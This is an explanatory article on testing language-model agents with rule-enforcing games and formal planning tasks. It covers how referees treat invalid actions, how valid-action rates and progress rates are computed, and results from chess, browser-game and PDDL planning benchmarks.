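# Testing language-model agents with multi-step games that enforce valid actions

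## How a game tests a language-model agent, and what makes an action valid

Researchers use games to test whether a language model can act over dozens or hundreds of steps that depend on one another. The games range from chess and poker to StarCraft, a war game in which players build an economy and an army at the same time. The game program keeps the true state of play, accepts or rejects each command, deducts the price of each purchase and determines the result, so researchers don't have to judge who won. The model interacts with the game through software called the harness, which turns the state of the game into text, passes on the model's commands, and may supply a memory or tools. The model and harness together form the agent, a system that repeatedly receives an observation and chooses an action.

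A game tests the agent, not the model alone. Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026), in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, write that for agents outside games, the harness shapes which actions are open to the model and how it recovers from a mistake. They also describe how long tasks go wrong. An agent may break a constraint, use up something it cannot get back, or mistake a halfway state for the finished task, and then base later decisions on the error. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which presents the Game Arena contests, uses "harness" for software that both connects a model to a game and enforces the rules. Those two jobs are better treated separately. The referee is the part of the game program that checks each proposed action and decides what happens when it is invalid. Two tests that use the same game and model can measure different things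 if their referees differ.

### One turn of a small game

*Legal Is Not Good* (Lucca, 2026) describes a game small enough to follow by hand. Lucca wrote it, under the name hexfolk, in November 2026, so that its rules could not have been in any model's training data. Two players share an 11-by-11 island of hexagonal tiles. Each starts with a capital city, one warrior and 5 stars. Cities produce stars, the only currency, which players spend on units, technologies, roads and walls. A player wins by capturing the enemy capital or by having the higher score after round 30. A city can train a new unit only when its own tile is empty.

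Suppose the warrior stands in the capital and a second warrior costs 2 stars (an invented price). The harness sends the agent a description of the board, and the agent answers `train warrior`. The engine checks the command against the game state and rejects it because a unit already occupies the capital's tile. If the agent had moved the warrior out first, the engine would have carried out the move, shown the new board, accepted `train warrior` as the next command and cut the agent's stars from 5 to 3. The agent continues one action at a time until it plays `end_turn`. The opponent then moves, and the engine declares a result after at most 30 rounds.

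This mistake is common. Lucca put the empty-tile rule in the prompt for two small models, but attempts to train in an occupied city still made up 75% of invalid moves for Llama 3.1 8B and 43% for Ministral 3B.

Nearly every test of this kind runs the same loop. At step *t* the engine holds a state *s*ₜ, which the player may not see in full. It renders an observation as text, receives an action *a*ₜ as text, and computes the next state from the rules: *s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ). *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a contest among 944 submitted agents in four games, in which players receive no reward until the game is over. Such a sparse signal is one reason to look at the individual actions as well as the result. Lucca's engine draws all its randomness from one starting number, the seed, so anyone can replay a whole game exactly from the seed and the list of actions.

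The rules define *T* only for valid actions, which are those the engine accepts and carries out in the current state. The test designer has to decide what happens after an invalid action.

### The conditions an action must meet

An engine can refuse a command on several grounds, and it usually checks them in a fixed order because, for example, it can't work out what a command costs until it has parsed it. The table continues the example in a variant of the game with made-up prices and a supply cap, which limits how many units a player can support until they build more capacity. The player has 5 stars, and the cap is two units.

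| Condition | Situation | Failing command | Reason for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable as a command | Any | "A stronger army would help before expanding." | The reply contains no command |
| In the game's vocabulary | Any | `train dragon` | The game has no dragons |
| Legal in the current state | One warrior, standing in the capital | `train warrior` | The tile is occupied |
| Affordable | One warrior, capital empty | `train knight`, price 8 stars | The player is 3 stars short |
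| Within supply | Two warriors, capital empty | `train warrior`, price 2 stars | The cap of two is already full |

Legality, price and supply are all preconditions that the game state must meet before the engine can carry out an action. Real engines often report them separately. BWAPI, a programming interface to StarCraft: Brood War, has distinct error codes for a site that cannot be built on (`Unbuildable_Location`), a missing technology (`Insufficient_Tech`), too little money (`Insufficient_Minerals`) and too little supply (`Insufficient_Supply`). Separate codes help with diagnosis because a supply error, unlike a misspelt command, may result from the agent's failure to build more capacity many turns earlier.

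The action vocabulary can be a closed list. The StarCraft II agent in *Hierarchical Expert Prompt for Large-Language-Model* (2025) has 72 commands, among them `TRAIN PROBE` and `BUILD PYLON`. The environment searches the model's reply for phrases in the right form and discards the illegal ones. Benchmarks differ in how they separate unreadable replies from actions outside the vocabulary. *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that play from images as well as text, has an "out-of-space" category that covers forbidden keys, unregistered actions, and calls with missing or malformed parameters. Another test might count those parameter errors as formatting errors. Comparing error types across benchmarks is therefore risky unless the categories match.

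*LLM CHESS* (2025) separates replies in which the program could find no action from readable requests for an illegal move, and the unreadable kind made up 62.1% of the errors. The balance depends heavily on the game. In Colonel Blotto, one of the four games in *MINDGAMES*, each player divides 20 units among three battlefields, so `[A7 B7 C6]` is valid and `[A8 B8 C8]` overspends by four. Among the Colonel Blotto games that failed in the final stage of the contest, 89.6% failed on format and 10.4% on a broken rule. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that must not contain any word on the board. Every Codenames failure in that stage was a readable clue that broke this rule, so a cleaner output format would not have prevented it.

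An action can be valid and still be useless. For example, a warrior can walk back and forth between two tiles for 30 rounds without making an invalid move. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, has a separate category for actions that are "formally valid but logically inconsistent with the goal". When Lucca restricted small models to legal moves, the models tended to end their turns with units at home and stars unspent.

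### What the referee does with an invalid action

A referee can respond to an invalid action in four main ways, which are not equivalent. It may return an error and allow another try, skip the turn, substitute a different action, or end the game.

A retry tests whether the agent can correct itself, but if retries carry no penalty, the score doesn't reflect how often it had to. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), where models try to discover a hidden rule, the engine allows up to three retries after malformed output and does not record them as turns. That is reasonable for a study of inductive reasoning but would be a poor choice for a study of reliability.

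An error message does not always help. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, took positions from Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello, wrote a failed move and the referee's message ("Illegal move: that column is already full.") into the transcript, and measured how likely the model then was to repeat the move. In pooled results from eight small models, the record of the failure made the failed move more likely, by a factor of about four per token of text. Most of the effect came from having the move in the transcript; the message that it had failed made little difference. Gumaan chose the failed moves by altering correct ones, so many were moves the model would not have played. Moves it was already inclined to play became less likely after the failure, but a model that always picks its most probable next token still repeated 38% of them. The effect appeared for illegal moves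 but not for legal, losing ones, and Llama 3.2 1B showed the opposite effect. The largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, so frontier models may behave quite differently.

When an invalid action forfeits the turn, the agent loses time, so the final score reflects both its knowledge of the rules and its strategy. In *MindTopo* (2026), a benchmark of spatial puzzles, an illegal action uses up a step and leaves the state unchanged. By default, the model sees the same board again with no message, so it has to notice for itself that nothing happened. Lucca's referee replaces an invalid move with `end_turn`, so an agent that gets its first command wrong loses the rest of its turn.

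When the referee replaces an invalid action, the score partly reflects the replacement. *BALROG* (2024), a collection of games for testing agents, notifies the agent that its action was invalid, carries out a default such as doing nothing or moving north, and logs the event. A default can also be a real strategic choice. The poker simulator in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces an illegal action with a call if calling is legal and a fold otherwise. If a reply is unreadable, the simulator asks for another, up to 60 times. Knowing how many of the calls the model chose itself would help in judging its appetite for risk.

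When an invalid action ends the game, even a strong player can lose through a notation error. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), a Chinese chess benchmark, Qwen 3.7 Max won more often than most models in the Sighted setting, yet forfeited 25.5% of its trials there through an invalid action or a missing command. Several other models won rarely even though they seldom forfeited. Forfeit rates also depended on what the agent could see. Mistral Large 3 forfeited 1.1% of its trials in the Sighted setting and 93.8% with a restricted observation.

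*MINDGAMES* uses all four responses in one contest. Colonel Blotto allows one retry, and a second invalid action in a row loses the game. An illegal clue in Codenames ends the game immediately, though some other malformed replies only lose a turn. In the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player chooses whether to cooperate with the others or betray them, the referee replaces any invalid action with "cooperate". One submission from the team Odyssean forfeited 77 of its 79 games of Colonel Blotto but none of its 152 games of Prisoner's Dilemma. The simpler choice of actions in Prisoner's Dilemma probably explains some of the gap, but the referee's rule also made forfeits impossible. The way a game handles invalid actions affects opponents' results too. The highest-ranked small agent in the contest's general track played 69 games of Codenames, and 34 of them ended because an opponent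 gave an illegal clue.

### Two early studies

Researchers were counting language models' invalid moves before anyone used the models as agents in the present sense. Feldman and Bucchiarone (2020), in *Navigating Human Language Models with Synthetic Agents*, used chess to test how faithfully a language model reflects the human behaviour in its training text, because chess has exact rules to check against. They turned about 23,000 recorded games into plain English sentences ("White moves pawn from c2 to c4"), trained the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 on them, and had it write more. A separate program checked each of the 156,316 moves in the output against the movement rules for that piece and found 503 illegal ones, or 0.32%. The error rate was 2.04% for queens, which have the most squares to choose from, and 0.03% for pawns. When the model was trained on less text, the error rate averaged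 over the six kinds of piece rose from 0.47% with the full collection to 22% with the smallest training set.

These numbers look better than many later ones because of how the test was set up. GPT-2 had no opponent and no goal, and the program checked its moves afterwards. The model also wrote in fragments of 100 characters, so the program could test whether a bishop can move in a given way, but probably not whether there was a bishop on that square.

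In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) tested whole plans rather than single moves. They asked models to break household tasks, such as making breakfast, into steps for VirtualHome, a simulated home, and scored each plan in two ways. A plan was executable if the simulator could parse every step and each step's preconditions were met when it was reached. For example, the fridge has to be open before anyone can take out the milk. Ten human judges separately decided whether the steps would accomplish the task.

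GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters wrote executable plans 39.4% of the time, against 7.8% for GPT-3 with 175 billion. But the judges accepted 77.9% of GPT-3's plans and only 29.3% of GPT-2's. They accepted 70.1% of the plans that people had written. Small models did well on executability largely because they copied the prompt's example, which was already executable, regardless of the task. Their plans were also shorter, 4.2 steps on average against 9.7, and a short plan has fewer preconditions to violate.

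Huang and colleagues then replaced each step GPT-3 wrote with the most similar of the 47,522 steps the simulator allows, and gave the model the replacement before it wrote the next step. They also chose a more relevant example for each prompt. Executability rose from 7.8% to 73.1%, but the share of plans the judges accepted fell to 66.1%, partly because some compound instructions had no equivalent single step and partly because some plans stopped too soon. None of these models received any information about the house or feedback on their plans, so the study tests planning in advance, not recovery. It still shows that executability and success need separate measurements, since copying an irrelevant example can raise executability without raising success.

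A game can test whether an agent's commands are valid, whether it respects scarce resources, including supplies it will need several turns later, and whether its plan lasts until the game ends. The test should report these results separately from the score, which may reflect skill, or a lucky deal and an opponent who forfeited.

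## How invalid actions are counted and what the count can prove

The valid-action rate is the share of an agent's proposed actions that the game engine accepts and carries out. It is the most direct measure of whether the agent can follow the game's rules. The invalid-action rate is the remaining share. Researchers compute these rates in several ways, which can produce very different figures for the same game.

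### One log, three rates

Suppose an agent plays 10 turns under a referee that allows retries. Of its 20 proposals, 2 are unreadable, 3 are illegal in the current state, 5 require more resources than the agent has, and the engine accepts the other 10, one per turn.

| Denominator | Calculation | Valid-action rate |
|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 10 ÷ 20 | 50% |
| Readable proposals | 10 ÷ 18 | 56% |
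| Turns, with retries allowed | 10 ÷ 10 | 100% |

The game could use 50% of the agent's output. Leaving out the unreadable replies raises this to 56%, which is closer to a measure of how well the agent knows the rules and its own budget. The 100% figure means only that the agent eventually found a valid action.

To predict how the agent would do without retries, we need the share of turns in which its first proposal was valid. None of these rates gives that share, because the totals don't show how the rejections were spread across turns. With ten rejections in ten turns, the share could be anywhere from 0%, if every turn had one rejection, to 90%, if all ten fell in a single turn.

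The gap can be just as wide in practice. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) had language models play chess against one another and sorted every attempted move as unreadable, illegal or legal. For OpenAI's o3, 51.1% were unreadable, 1.6% were illegal and 47.3% were legal. So o3's validity rate was below half when counting all attempts, but about 97% when counting only readable moves. It ranked second of 37 entries, behind a chess program built to play like a human amateur. The referee allowed five retries before a forfeit, and o3 usually recovered. Without retries, it would probably have forfeited almost every game.

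Averaging across games is a further choice. *GameWorld* pools all its runs:

invalid-action rate = 1 − (valid actions in all runs ÷ proposed actions in all runs)

When proposals from all runs are pooled, a run with many proposals weighs more than a short one. Suppose nine runs have 10 proposals each, all valid, and a tenth has 100 proposals, half of them invalid. The pooled valid-action rate is 140 ÷ 190, or 74%, but the average of the ten separate rates is 95%. *VAM* (2026), a study that trains language models on chess, reports its measure of move quality both ways, with each game weighted equally and with each move weighted equally.

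Some tests count games instead of actions. In the final stage of *MINDGAMES*, 38.6% of Codenames games contained an error. There were 339 illegal clues in 879 games, and a game averaged 6.5 turns, so only about 6% of turns contained an error. Other tests leave errors out of the record. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, unrecorded retries let every model complete every game, so a rate based on recorded turns would show no formatting failures.

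### How errors add up

If the first invalid action ends the game, a small error rate does a lot of damage. Let *p* be the chance that any one action is valid. The chance of surviving *n* steps is then

*S*(*n*) = *p*ⁿ

An agent that chooses a valid action 98% of the time (*p* = 0.98) has about a 36% chance of getting through 50 steps (*n* = 50) without an invalid one, since 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36. At 99% the chance rises to 61%, and a 90% chance requires valid actions roughly 99.8% of the time.

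The formula assumes that *p* is the same at every step and that an error at one step does not affect the next. Neither assumption holds for real agents, so the result can be too high or too low.

Some situations are much harder than others. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) tests models on single positions from the board game Ludo. Qwen-Plus made illegal moves in 4% of positions overall, but in 43% of those where the dice would carry a piece past the finish. A weaker model, Qwen-2.5-7B, made illegal moves in about 40% of positions overall, but never in the three categories of position where it had rolled a six. If a 50-step game has 48 steps that an agent always gets right and 2 that it gets right half the time, the agent's average validity is 98%, as before, but it finishes only 25% of games without an invalid action, because every game contains both hard steps.

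Differences between runs have the opposite effect. If half the runs are flawless and the other half have 96% validity per step, the average is again 98%, but about 56% of runs finish without an invalid action. Gumaan cites a figure from *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* that suggests errors are concentrated in some runs. When trials could continue after a rejected move, the referee rejected one call in three in failed trials and roughly one in fifteen in successful ones. The errors may have caused the failures, or difficult positions may have caused both.

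Models also repeat their errors. Suppose the referee allows one retry, and the retry has an independent 98% chance of being valid. Then 98% of runs would survive 50 steps. But if models repeated the invalid move 38% of the time, as Gumaan found in small models, at most 68% of runs would survive. In the same experiments, telling the models not to repeat the move made no difference. Blocking the exact move stopped the repeats, but the models still played other illegal moves.

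A test can avoid these assumptions by recording, at each step, the share of runs that have not yet made an invalid action. This measures survival instead of inferring it from a single rate, but it takes more runs.

### An agent that always passes

An agent that plays `end_turn` on every turn has a valid-action rate of 100% but will lose to any opponent that attacks. Lucca's small models, which mostly passed when restricted to legal moves, lost most of their games to a player choosing legal moves at random. The random player in the chess tournament run by Liu and colleagues also had perfect validity, because the program supplied it with the legal moves, but it ranked 24th.

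Agents can also raise their share of valid actions by issuing queries. In *SkillGen*, Ding, Shao and colleagues (2025) developed a way of choosing examples for an agent's prompt and tested it on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. Without examples, 34.3% of GPT-4o-mini's actions were valid and it completed 7.7% of tasks. With the new prompts, the share of valid actions fell to 25.3% and completion rose to 40.2%. Ding and colleagues explain that agents without examples kept issuing queries such as "check valid action", which count as valid because the simulator accepts them but don't advance the experiment.

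Validity therefore needs to be paired with a measure that stays at zero when the agent does nothing useful. The game's final result can serve this purpose, but it is sometimes too coarse. If every agent loses, it doesn't distinguish an agent that nearly won from one that never moved.

### Progress rate and the area under its curve

The progress rate gives partial credit. In its simplest form, a designer divides a task into *K* subgoals and the agent's score is the share it reaches:

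progress rate = subgoals reached at any step ÷ *K*

Ding and colleagues use this definition. They took their subgoals from *AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of nine kinds of task that includes text games, household chores and websites. One chore has four subgoals: open the fridge, take the egg, clean it and put it in the microwave. An agent that stops after cleaning the egg has completed three of the four, so it scores 75%.

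The original formula is slightly different. At each step, Ma and colleagues calculate the share of subgoals that the current state matches, and the progress rate is the highest share so far. The two formulas agree as long as subgoals stay reached. If a subgoal requires the fridge to be open, and the agent opens it but later closes it, the first formula keeps the credit. Ma and colleagues' formula, read literally, does not add that credit to subgoals reached after the fridge is closed.

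Games with a running score can do without subgoals. *GameWorld* reads a number from the game, such as coins collected, and computes

progress = (best score reached − starting score) ÷ (target score − starting score)

The result is limited to the range from 0 to 1. When an agent loses its last life, the game restarts within the same budget of 100 actions, and the best score carries over. This keeps one early mistake from ruining a good run. It also means that 60% progress can come from the first attempt or the fifth, and that an agent gets full credit for a position it reached and then lost.

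Progress rate ignores speed. The area under the progress curve, which Ding and colleagues also report, plots progress against steps and averages the height of the curve. If *p*ᵢ is the progress at step *i* and the record covers *n* steps,

area = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ₋₁ + *p*ᵢ)/2, summed from *i* = 1 to *n*

Suppose two agents have 8 steps for the egg task. One reaches the four subgoals in steps 1 to 4 and stays at 100%. The other makes no progress for four steps, then reaches them in steps 5 to 8. Both have a progress rate of 100%, but the areas under their progress curves are 0.75 and 0.25. The comparison works only if both curves cover the same number of steps. If the fast agent's record stopped at step 4, when it finished, its area would drop to 0.5. A slow agent whose progress rose evenly would also get 0.5, however long it took.

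#### Who chooses the subgoals

Subgoals are usually labelled by the people who built the benchmark. Ma and colleagues labelled theirs by hand and list their reliance on human labels as a limitation. To check the resulting progress rate, four of them rated 60 runs on each of eight tasks without seeing the automatic scores. Their average ratings correlated with the progress rate at above 0.95 on every task. That agreement is strong, but it would be more convincing from outside raters, since these four helped build the benchmark and probably shared a view of how each task should unfold.

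The choice of subgoals can distort the score. With equal weights, opening a fridge counts as a quarter of the job. Some subgoals need hardly any skill. In an example that Ding and colleagues describe from a grid-navigation task, the agent must go to a red ball, and the two subgoals are seeing the ball and having it one step ahead, so an agent that only sees the ball has made 50% progress. Necessary steps can also earn no credit. In a task about heating an apple, the agent gets none for walking to the microwave and opening it, although it must do both to heat the apple.

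Strategy games pose a more serious problem because there may be several ways to win. Ma and colleagues edited about 5% of their problems so that each goal had a single sequence of subgoals, but doing that for a war game seems very hard. In Lucca's island game, a designer might award progress for founding cities and training units. An agent that marched its first warrior into an undefended enemy capital would then win with almost no progress, while one that built steadily and lost would score well. Evaluations should therefore report progress alongside the final result.

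### Invalid actions in browser games

*GameWorld* reports validity, progress and success for the same agents, so its results show how much information the invalid-action rate adds to the other two measures. It contains 170 tasks in 34 browser games and tests 13 models through two interfaces. Agents either control the mouse and keyboard directly or choose from named actions such as `move_left`, which the harness turns into key presses. Five models use both interfaces, making 18 agents in all.

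The benchmark splits invalid actions into calls outside the action space, such as the invented `craft_a_workbench()`, and missing tool calls. A tool call is missing when the model produces no command the program can run, often because its reasoning was so long that the output was cut off before the command was complete.

| Model | Interface | Invalid | Missing call | Outside action space | Success | Progress |
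|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | Named actions | 8.3% | 7.6% | 0.7% | 14.1% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Named actions | 2.7% | 2.7% | <0.1% | 12.4% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Mouse and keyboard | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0% | 12.9% | 30.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Mouse and keyboard | 0.4% | <0.1% | 0.4% | 12.4% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Named actions | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0% | 13.5% | 30.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Named actions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.6% | 40.6% |
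| Gemini 3 Flash | Named actions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 21.2% | 41.9% |

The other 11 agents had invalid-action rates below 0.1%. Their success rates ranged from 14.1% to 20.6%, compared with 55.3% for a human novice given the same number of actions. None of the agents could play well, although almost all of them could issue valid commands.

The invalid-action rate is also a poor guide to how the weaker agents rank. GLM-4.6V had by far the highest rate but made exactly as much progress as Qwen3-VL-235B, which had almost no invalid actions. This is partly because the referee ignores invalid calls, so an agent with an 8.3% rate loses at most about eight of its 100 actions. If the first invalid call had ended the run, GLM-4.6V would probably have come last. Qwen3-VL-30B made nearly all its invalid actions when using named actions rather than the mouse and keyboard, but its progress was the same with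 both. Its rate reflects how well the model and harness match more than it reflects the model itself.

These rates are also low because *GameWorld* checks whether the agent is allowed to press a key, not whether pressing it makes sense in the current state. Jumping into a wall counts as valid, while moving a unit into the sea in Lucca's game presumably would not. This makes the rates hard to compare with those from other tests. A 0% rate here rules out formatting errors and forbidden controls, but it is no evidence that the agent understands preconditions such as price or supply.

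### An older comparison

Ma and colleagues had already published validity alongside results in 2024. The models are long out of date, but the comparison is still useful because their valid-action rates varied so much. These are averages over the nine kinds of task:

| Model | Valid actions | Progress | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 70.0% | 47.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.2% | 41.4% | 19.7% |
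| Vicuna-13b-16k | 68.7% | 23.1% | 4.3% |
| Text-Davinci-003 | 58.9% | 37.2% | 16.2% |

Text-Davinci-003 produced valid actions much less often than GPT-3.5-Turbo but did almost as well. It did far better than Vicuna, which produced valid actions more often than Text-Davinci-003. Ma and colleagues conclude that Text-Davinci-003 was weak at producing usable commands but good at planning.

Text-Davinci-003 had a low average share of valid actions largely because of grid navigation (15.9%) and websites (23.7%). In the two groups of games, its actions were valid about as often as GPT-3.5-Turbo's (97.9% against 99.8% in text adventures, and 72.6% against 66.0% in planning puzzles), and it made more progress in both. So its success in the games, at least, did not come despite many invalid actions.

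In ScienceWorld, only 22.8% of GPT-4's actions were valid, but it completed 52.2% of the tasks. Lemur-70b completed only 5.6%, although 47.8% of its actions were valid. In the text adventures, nearly every model chose valid actions more than 96% of the time, but 13 of the 19 models never finished an adventure. A high rate of valid actions was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for success in these tests, all of which let the agent continue after an error.

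### What a report of validity must state

To interpret a valid-action rate, readers need to know its denominator, among other facts about the test. Ideally, the report also gives the raw counts for each kind of error so that readers can compute the other rates. Requests for information need a separate count, because otherwise an agent can raise its valid-action rate by making more of them.

The report must also give the retry rule and the penalty once retries run out. *VAM* allows three attempts at a move before a forfeit. Liu and colleagues allow five retries, yet 31.1% of their games ended because a player failed to produce a legal move, compared with 25.2% that ended in checkmate. A reader who saw only the win rates would mistake many of those forfeits for good play by the opponent.

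Finally, anyone reporting the count must state whether the agent could see the legal moves. When Liu and colleagues listed them in the prompt, 0.5% of DeepSeek-V3's attempts were illegal, compared with 40.8% without the list. *LLM CHESS* instead lets the model request the list.

An adequate statement for the log at the start of this discussion would be: "The engine accepted 10 of 20 proposals over 10 turns and rejected 2 as unreadable, 3 as illegal and 5 as unaffordable. The agent could retry without limit or penalty and had no list of legal moves."

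## Planning tasks in which a formal model of the rules checks every action

People can disagree about the subgoals used to calculate a progress rate, and a lost game isn't enough to tell whether the player could have won. Researchers in automated planning, a field much older than language models, avoid both problems by writing the rules of a task in a formal language. A program can then check whether each action in a plan is valid and whether the plan reaches the goal. If the task is small enough, the program can also work out whether any plan could reach it. These tasks are much simpler than StarCraft because they have no opponent and no randomness, but chance events in the task therefore can't explain a good result.

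### A validator at work

A planning task consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a start state *s*₀ and a set of goal states *G*, together with the same function *T* that gives the next state in a game. *T* has no value if the current state does not meet the action's preconditions. To check a plan *a*₁, ..., *a*ₙ, a validator computes

*s*ₜ = *T*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ) for *t* = 1, ..., *n*

The plan is executable if every step has a value. It solves the task if the last state, *s*ₙ, also belongs to *G*.

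Planning researchers usually write tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file defines the actions with their preconditions and effects, and another lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. A standard program called VAL checks a plan against both files and reports the first step that fails and its unmet preconditions.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, include a task about two servers, here called s1 and s2. Units of traffic called buckets run on the servers. Bucket b1 is on s1, b2 is on s2, and b3 has no server yet. The goal is to have all three buckets on s1 and to switch s2 off. In the original task each server can hold three buckets, and a four-step plan works. Suppose instead that s1 can hold only two. (The table leaves out the region and service that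 `assign-bucket` also has to name.)

| Step | Action | Capacity or other key condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `unassign-bucket b2 s2` | b2 is on s2: true | s2 is empty |
| 2 | `assign-bucket b2 s1` | 1 + 1 ≤ 2: true | s1 holds two buckets |
| 3 | `assign-bucket b3 s1` | 2 + 1 ≤ 2: false | The validator stops |
| 4 | `power-off s2` | Not checked | |

The fourth action would have been possible, since s2 is empty, but the plan has already failed. With the original capacity, the third check is 2 + 1 ≤ 3, and the same plan succeeds.

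The lower capacity also makes the task impossible, because the goal needs three buckets on a server that holds two, and no action changes a server's capacity. VAL can't detect this because it only checks the plan it receives. To show that no plan works, someone has to give an argument like this one or have a program search every state reachable from the start.

### Whole plans and step-by-step acting

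The study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, published in October 2026, contains 50 tasks in five domains. Two of the ten tasks in each domain are unsolvable. Three domains are old planning problems: restacking blocks (Blocksworld), carrying balls between rooms with a two-handed robot (Gripper) and delivering packages by truck and plane (Logistics). The researchers gave the objects in these domains random names to make memorised plans less useful. The other two domains, the servers and a hospital that must place patients in clean and suitable beds, are new. A breadth-first search found the shortest plan for every solvable task, and these plans range from 2 to 63 actions. The models saw only an English description of the rules and the situation, not the PDDL.

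In the whole-plan setting, a model reads the description and returns either a complete plan or the word UNSOLVABLE. In the acting setting, an agent makes one call at a time, either to get information, such as the current state, or to carry out an action. An impossible action ends the episode immediately, but a call that names an unknown object only returns an error.

The study tested four models with six prompting methods in the whole-plan setting and three agent designs in the acting setting, which gives 4 × 50 × 9 = 1,800 episodes. The simplest agent design, ReAct, has the model write brief reasoning before each call. No other agent design beat it for any model, so its column below also shows the best acting result for each model. All figures are shares of the 40 solvable tasks.

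| Model | Whole plan, direct prompt | Whole plan, best method | Acting, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% |

Every model did worse when it acted step by step than when it wrote a whole plan. The best result was 31 of 40 tasks with whole plans and 16 of 40 with step-by-step acting. The 95% intervals are wide (65–90% and 25–55%) because there were few tasks and each configuration ran only once. The study didn't test whether the difference between the two settings was statistically significant, but acting scored lower in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and domain, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

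Impossible actions account for 84% of the failed acting episodes on solvable tasks. They ended 66–68% of all acting episodes on these tasks, depending on the agent design. Under each prompting method, 46–64% of whole plans also contained at least one impossible action. Plans that were executable but missed the goal were rarer, though not for every model. With a direct prompt, 45% of Flash-Lite's plans were executable but only 25% reached the goal.

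The Critic design, in which a second call to the same model reviews each action before the agent takes it, again shows why executability needs to be paired with another measure. With GPT-4o-mini, 30% of Critic episodes were executable, the highest rate of the three designs for that model, but none succeeded. An episode that runs out of calls without an impossible action still counts as executable. Across the four models, this happened more often with the Critic (15.0% of episodes) than with ReAct (0.6%) because every rejected proposal used up a call.

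The agents rarely queried the current state before acting. Only 7.3% of actions came after a state query made since the previous action, and in 58% of the episodes with any action the agent never queried the state at all. Only the agent's actions change the state in these tasks, so an agent that tracked its own actions perfectly would not need to query it. These agents evidently did not keep track, and a query would have exposed most of the impossible actions. It is less certain that they would have used the information well, because no version of the experiment forced them to query the state.

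Elaborate prompting did not clearly help. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason in writing before it gives its plan, raised GPT-4o's success rate from 57.5% to 77.5%. GPT-4o solved nine tasks that it had failed without the method and failed one that it had solved. No such gain remained statistically significant after correction for testing many methods at once, which with 40 tasks would have required a difference of at least 25 percentage points. Tree of Thoughts, which samples several continuations and keeps the ones the model rates highest, used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct prompt and lowered success for three of the four models.

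Plan length alone did not determine difficulty. Logistics tasks need 9 to 63 actions and Blocksworld tasks 4 to 14, yet whole plans succeeded 30.2% of the time in both. If every action carried the same risk of failure, as in the survival formula *S*(*n*) = *p*ⁿ, plans would have succeeded far less often in Logistics. Short Blocksworld plans are difficult because the subgoals interfere with one another, so a block placed correctly now may have to move again later.

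### Can acting be harder than planning ahead?

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues argue that the acting setting is never harder than the whole-plan setting, so any shortfall must come from the agent. Their proof constructs an agent that behaves like a whole-plan model. It first makes four queries, for the task overview, the objects, the rules for each action and the current state. From the answers it rebuilds the description that the whole-plan model receives, and it works out a full plan before acting. It then carries out the plan one action at a time and declares that it has finished. Because the rules are deterministic, each action meets the same conditions that the validator would have checked, so the agent succeeds whenever the plan would have.

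The argument depends on a large enough budget. An agent with a plan of *m* actions makes *m* + 5 calls: four queries, the actions and the final declaration. The benchmark allows 20 calls or three times the length of the shortest plan, whichever is greater. A task with a two-step solution therefore allows a plan of up to 15 actions, and a task that needs 63 steps allows up to 184. Every successful whole plan in the study would have fitted. The budget also allows a state query before each step of a shortest plan. It is therefore ample, although the agents did not know what it was.

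The condition that the agent has access to the task description is a weaker point. The agent's first message contains an instruction to solve the current episode and some advice on using the tools, but not the task itself. The four queries supply everything that defines the task, so the condition holds mathematically, but the wording differs from the whole-plan description. In the server task, the whole-plan description states that all three buckets must end up on s1, while the overview for acting agents asks for traffic "consolidated onto one server if possible", with s2 switched off. These goals are equivalent, but the model has to work that out. The agent in the proof rebuilds the original description exactly, and none of the three agent designs in the study did anything similar.

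So the proof shows that neither the rules nor the budget caused the failures. It doesn't separate the model's judgement from the way the harness presents the task, which Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues list as a possible cause. They think the most likely cause is overconfidence, with agents committing to single actions before they have a complete plan. They point out that looking too little can't fully explain the failures, because the whole-plan models could not look at all and did better. Pasting the whole-plan description into the agent's first message would be an easy way to test whether the presentation matters.

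The argument also depends on agents being able to gather information without penalty. In a strategy game where the clock runs while an agent reads the board, the four opening queries would use up time, and planning ahead could have an advantage.

### Results for reasoning models

The October 2026 study tested four models that were old by then. The GPT-4o versions date from the summer of 2024, and the researchers excluded models trained to reason at length before answering, because that training already provides some of what the prompting methods are meant to add. The study's success rates are therefore a poor guide to what later models can do.

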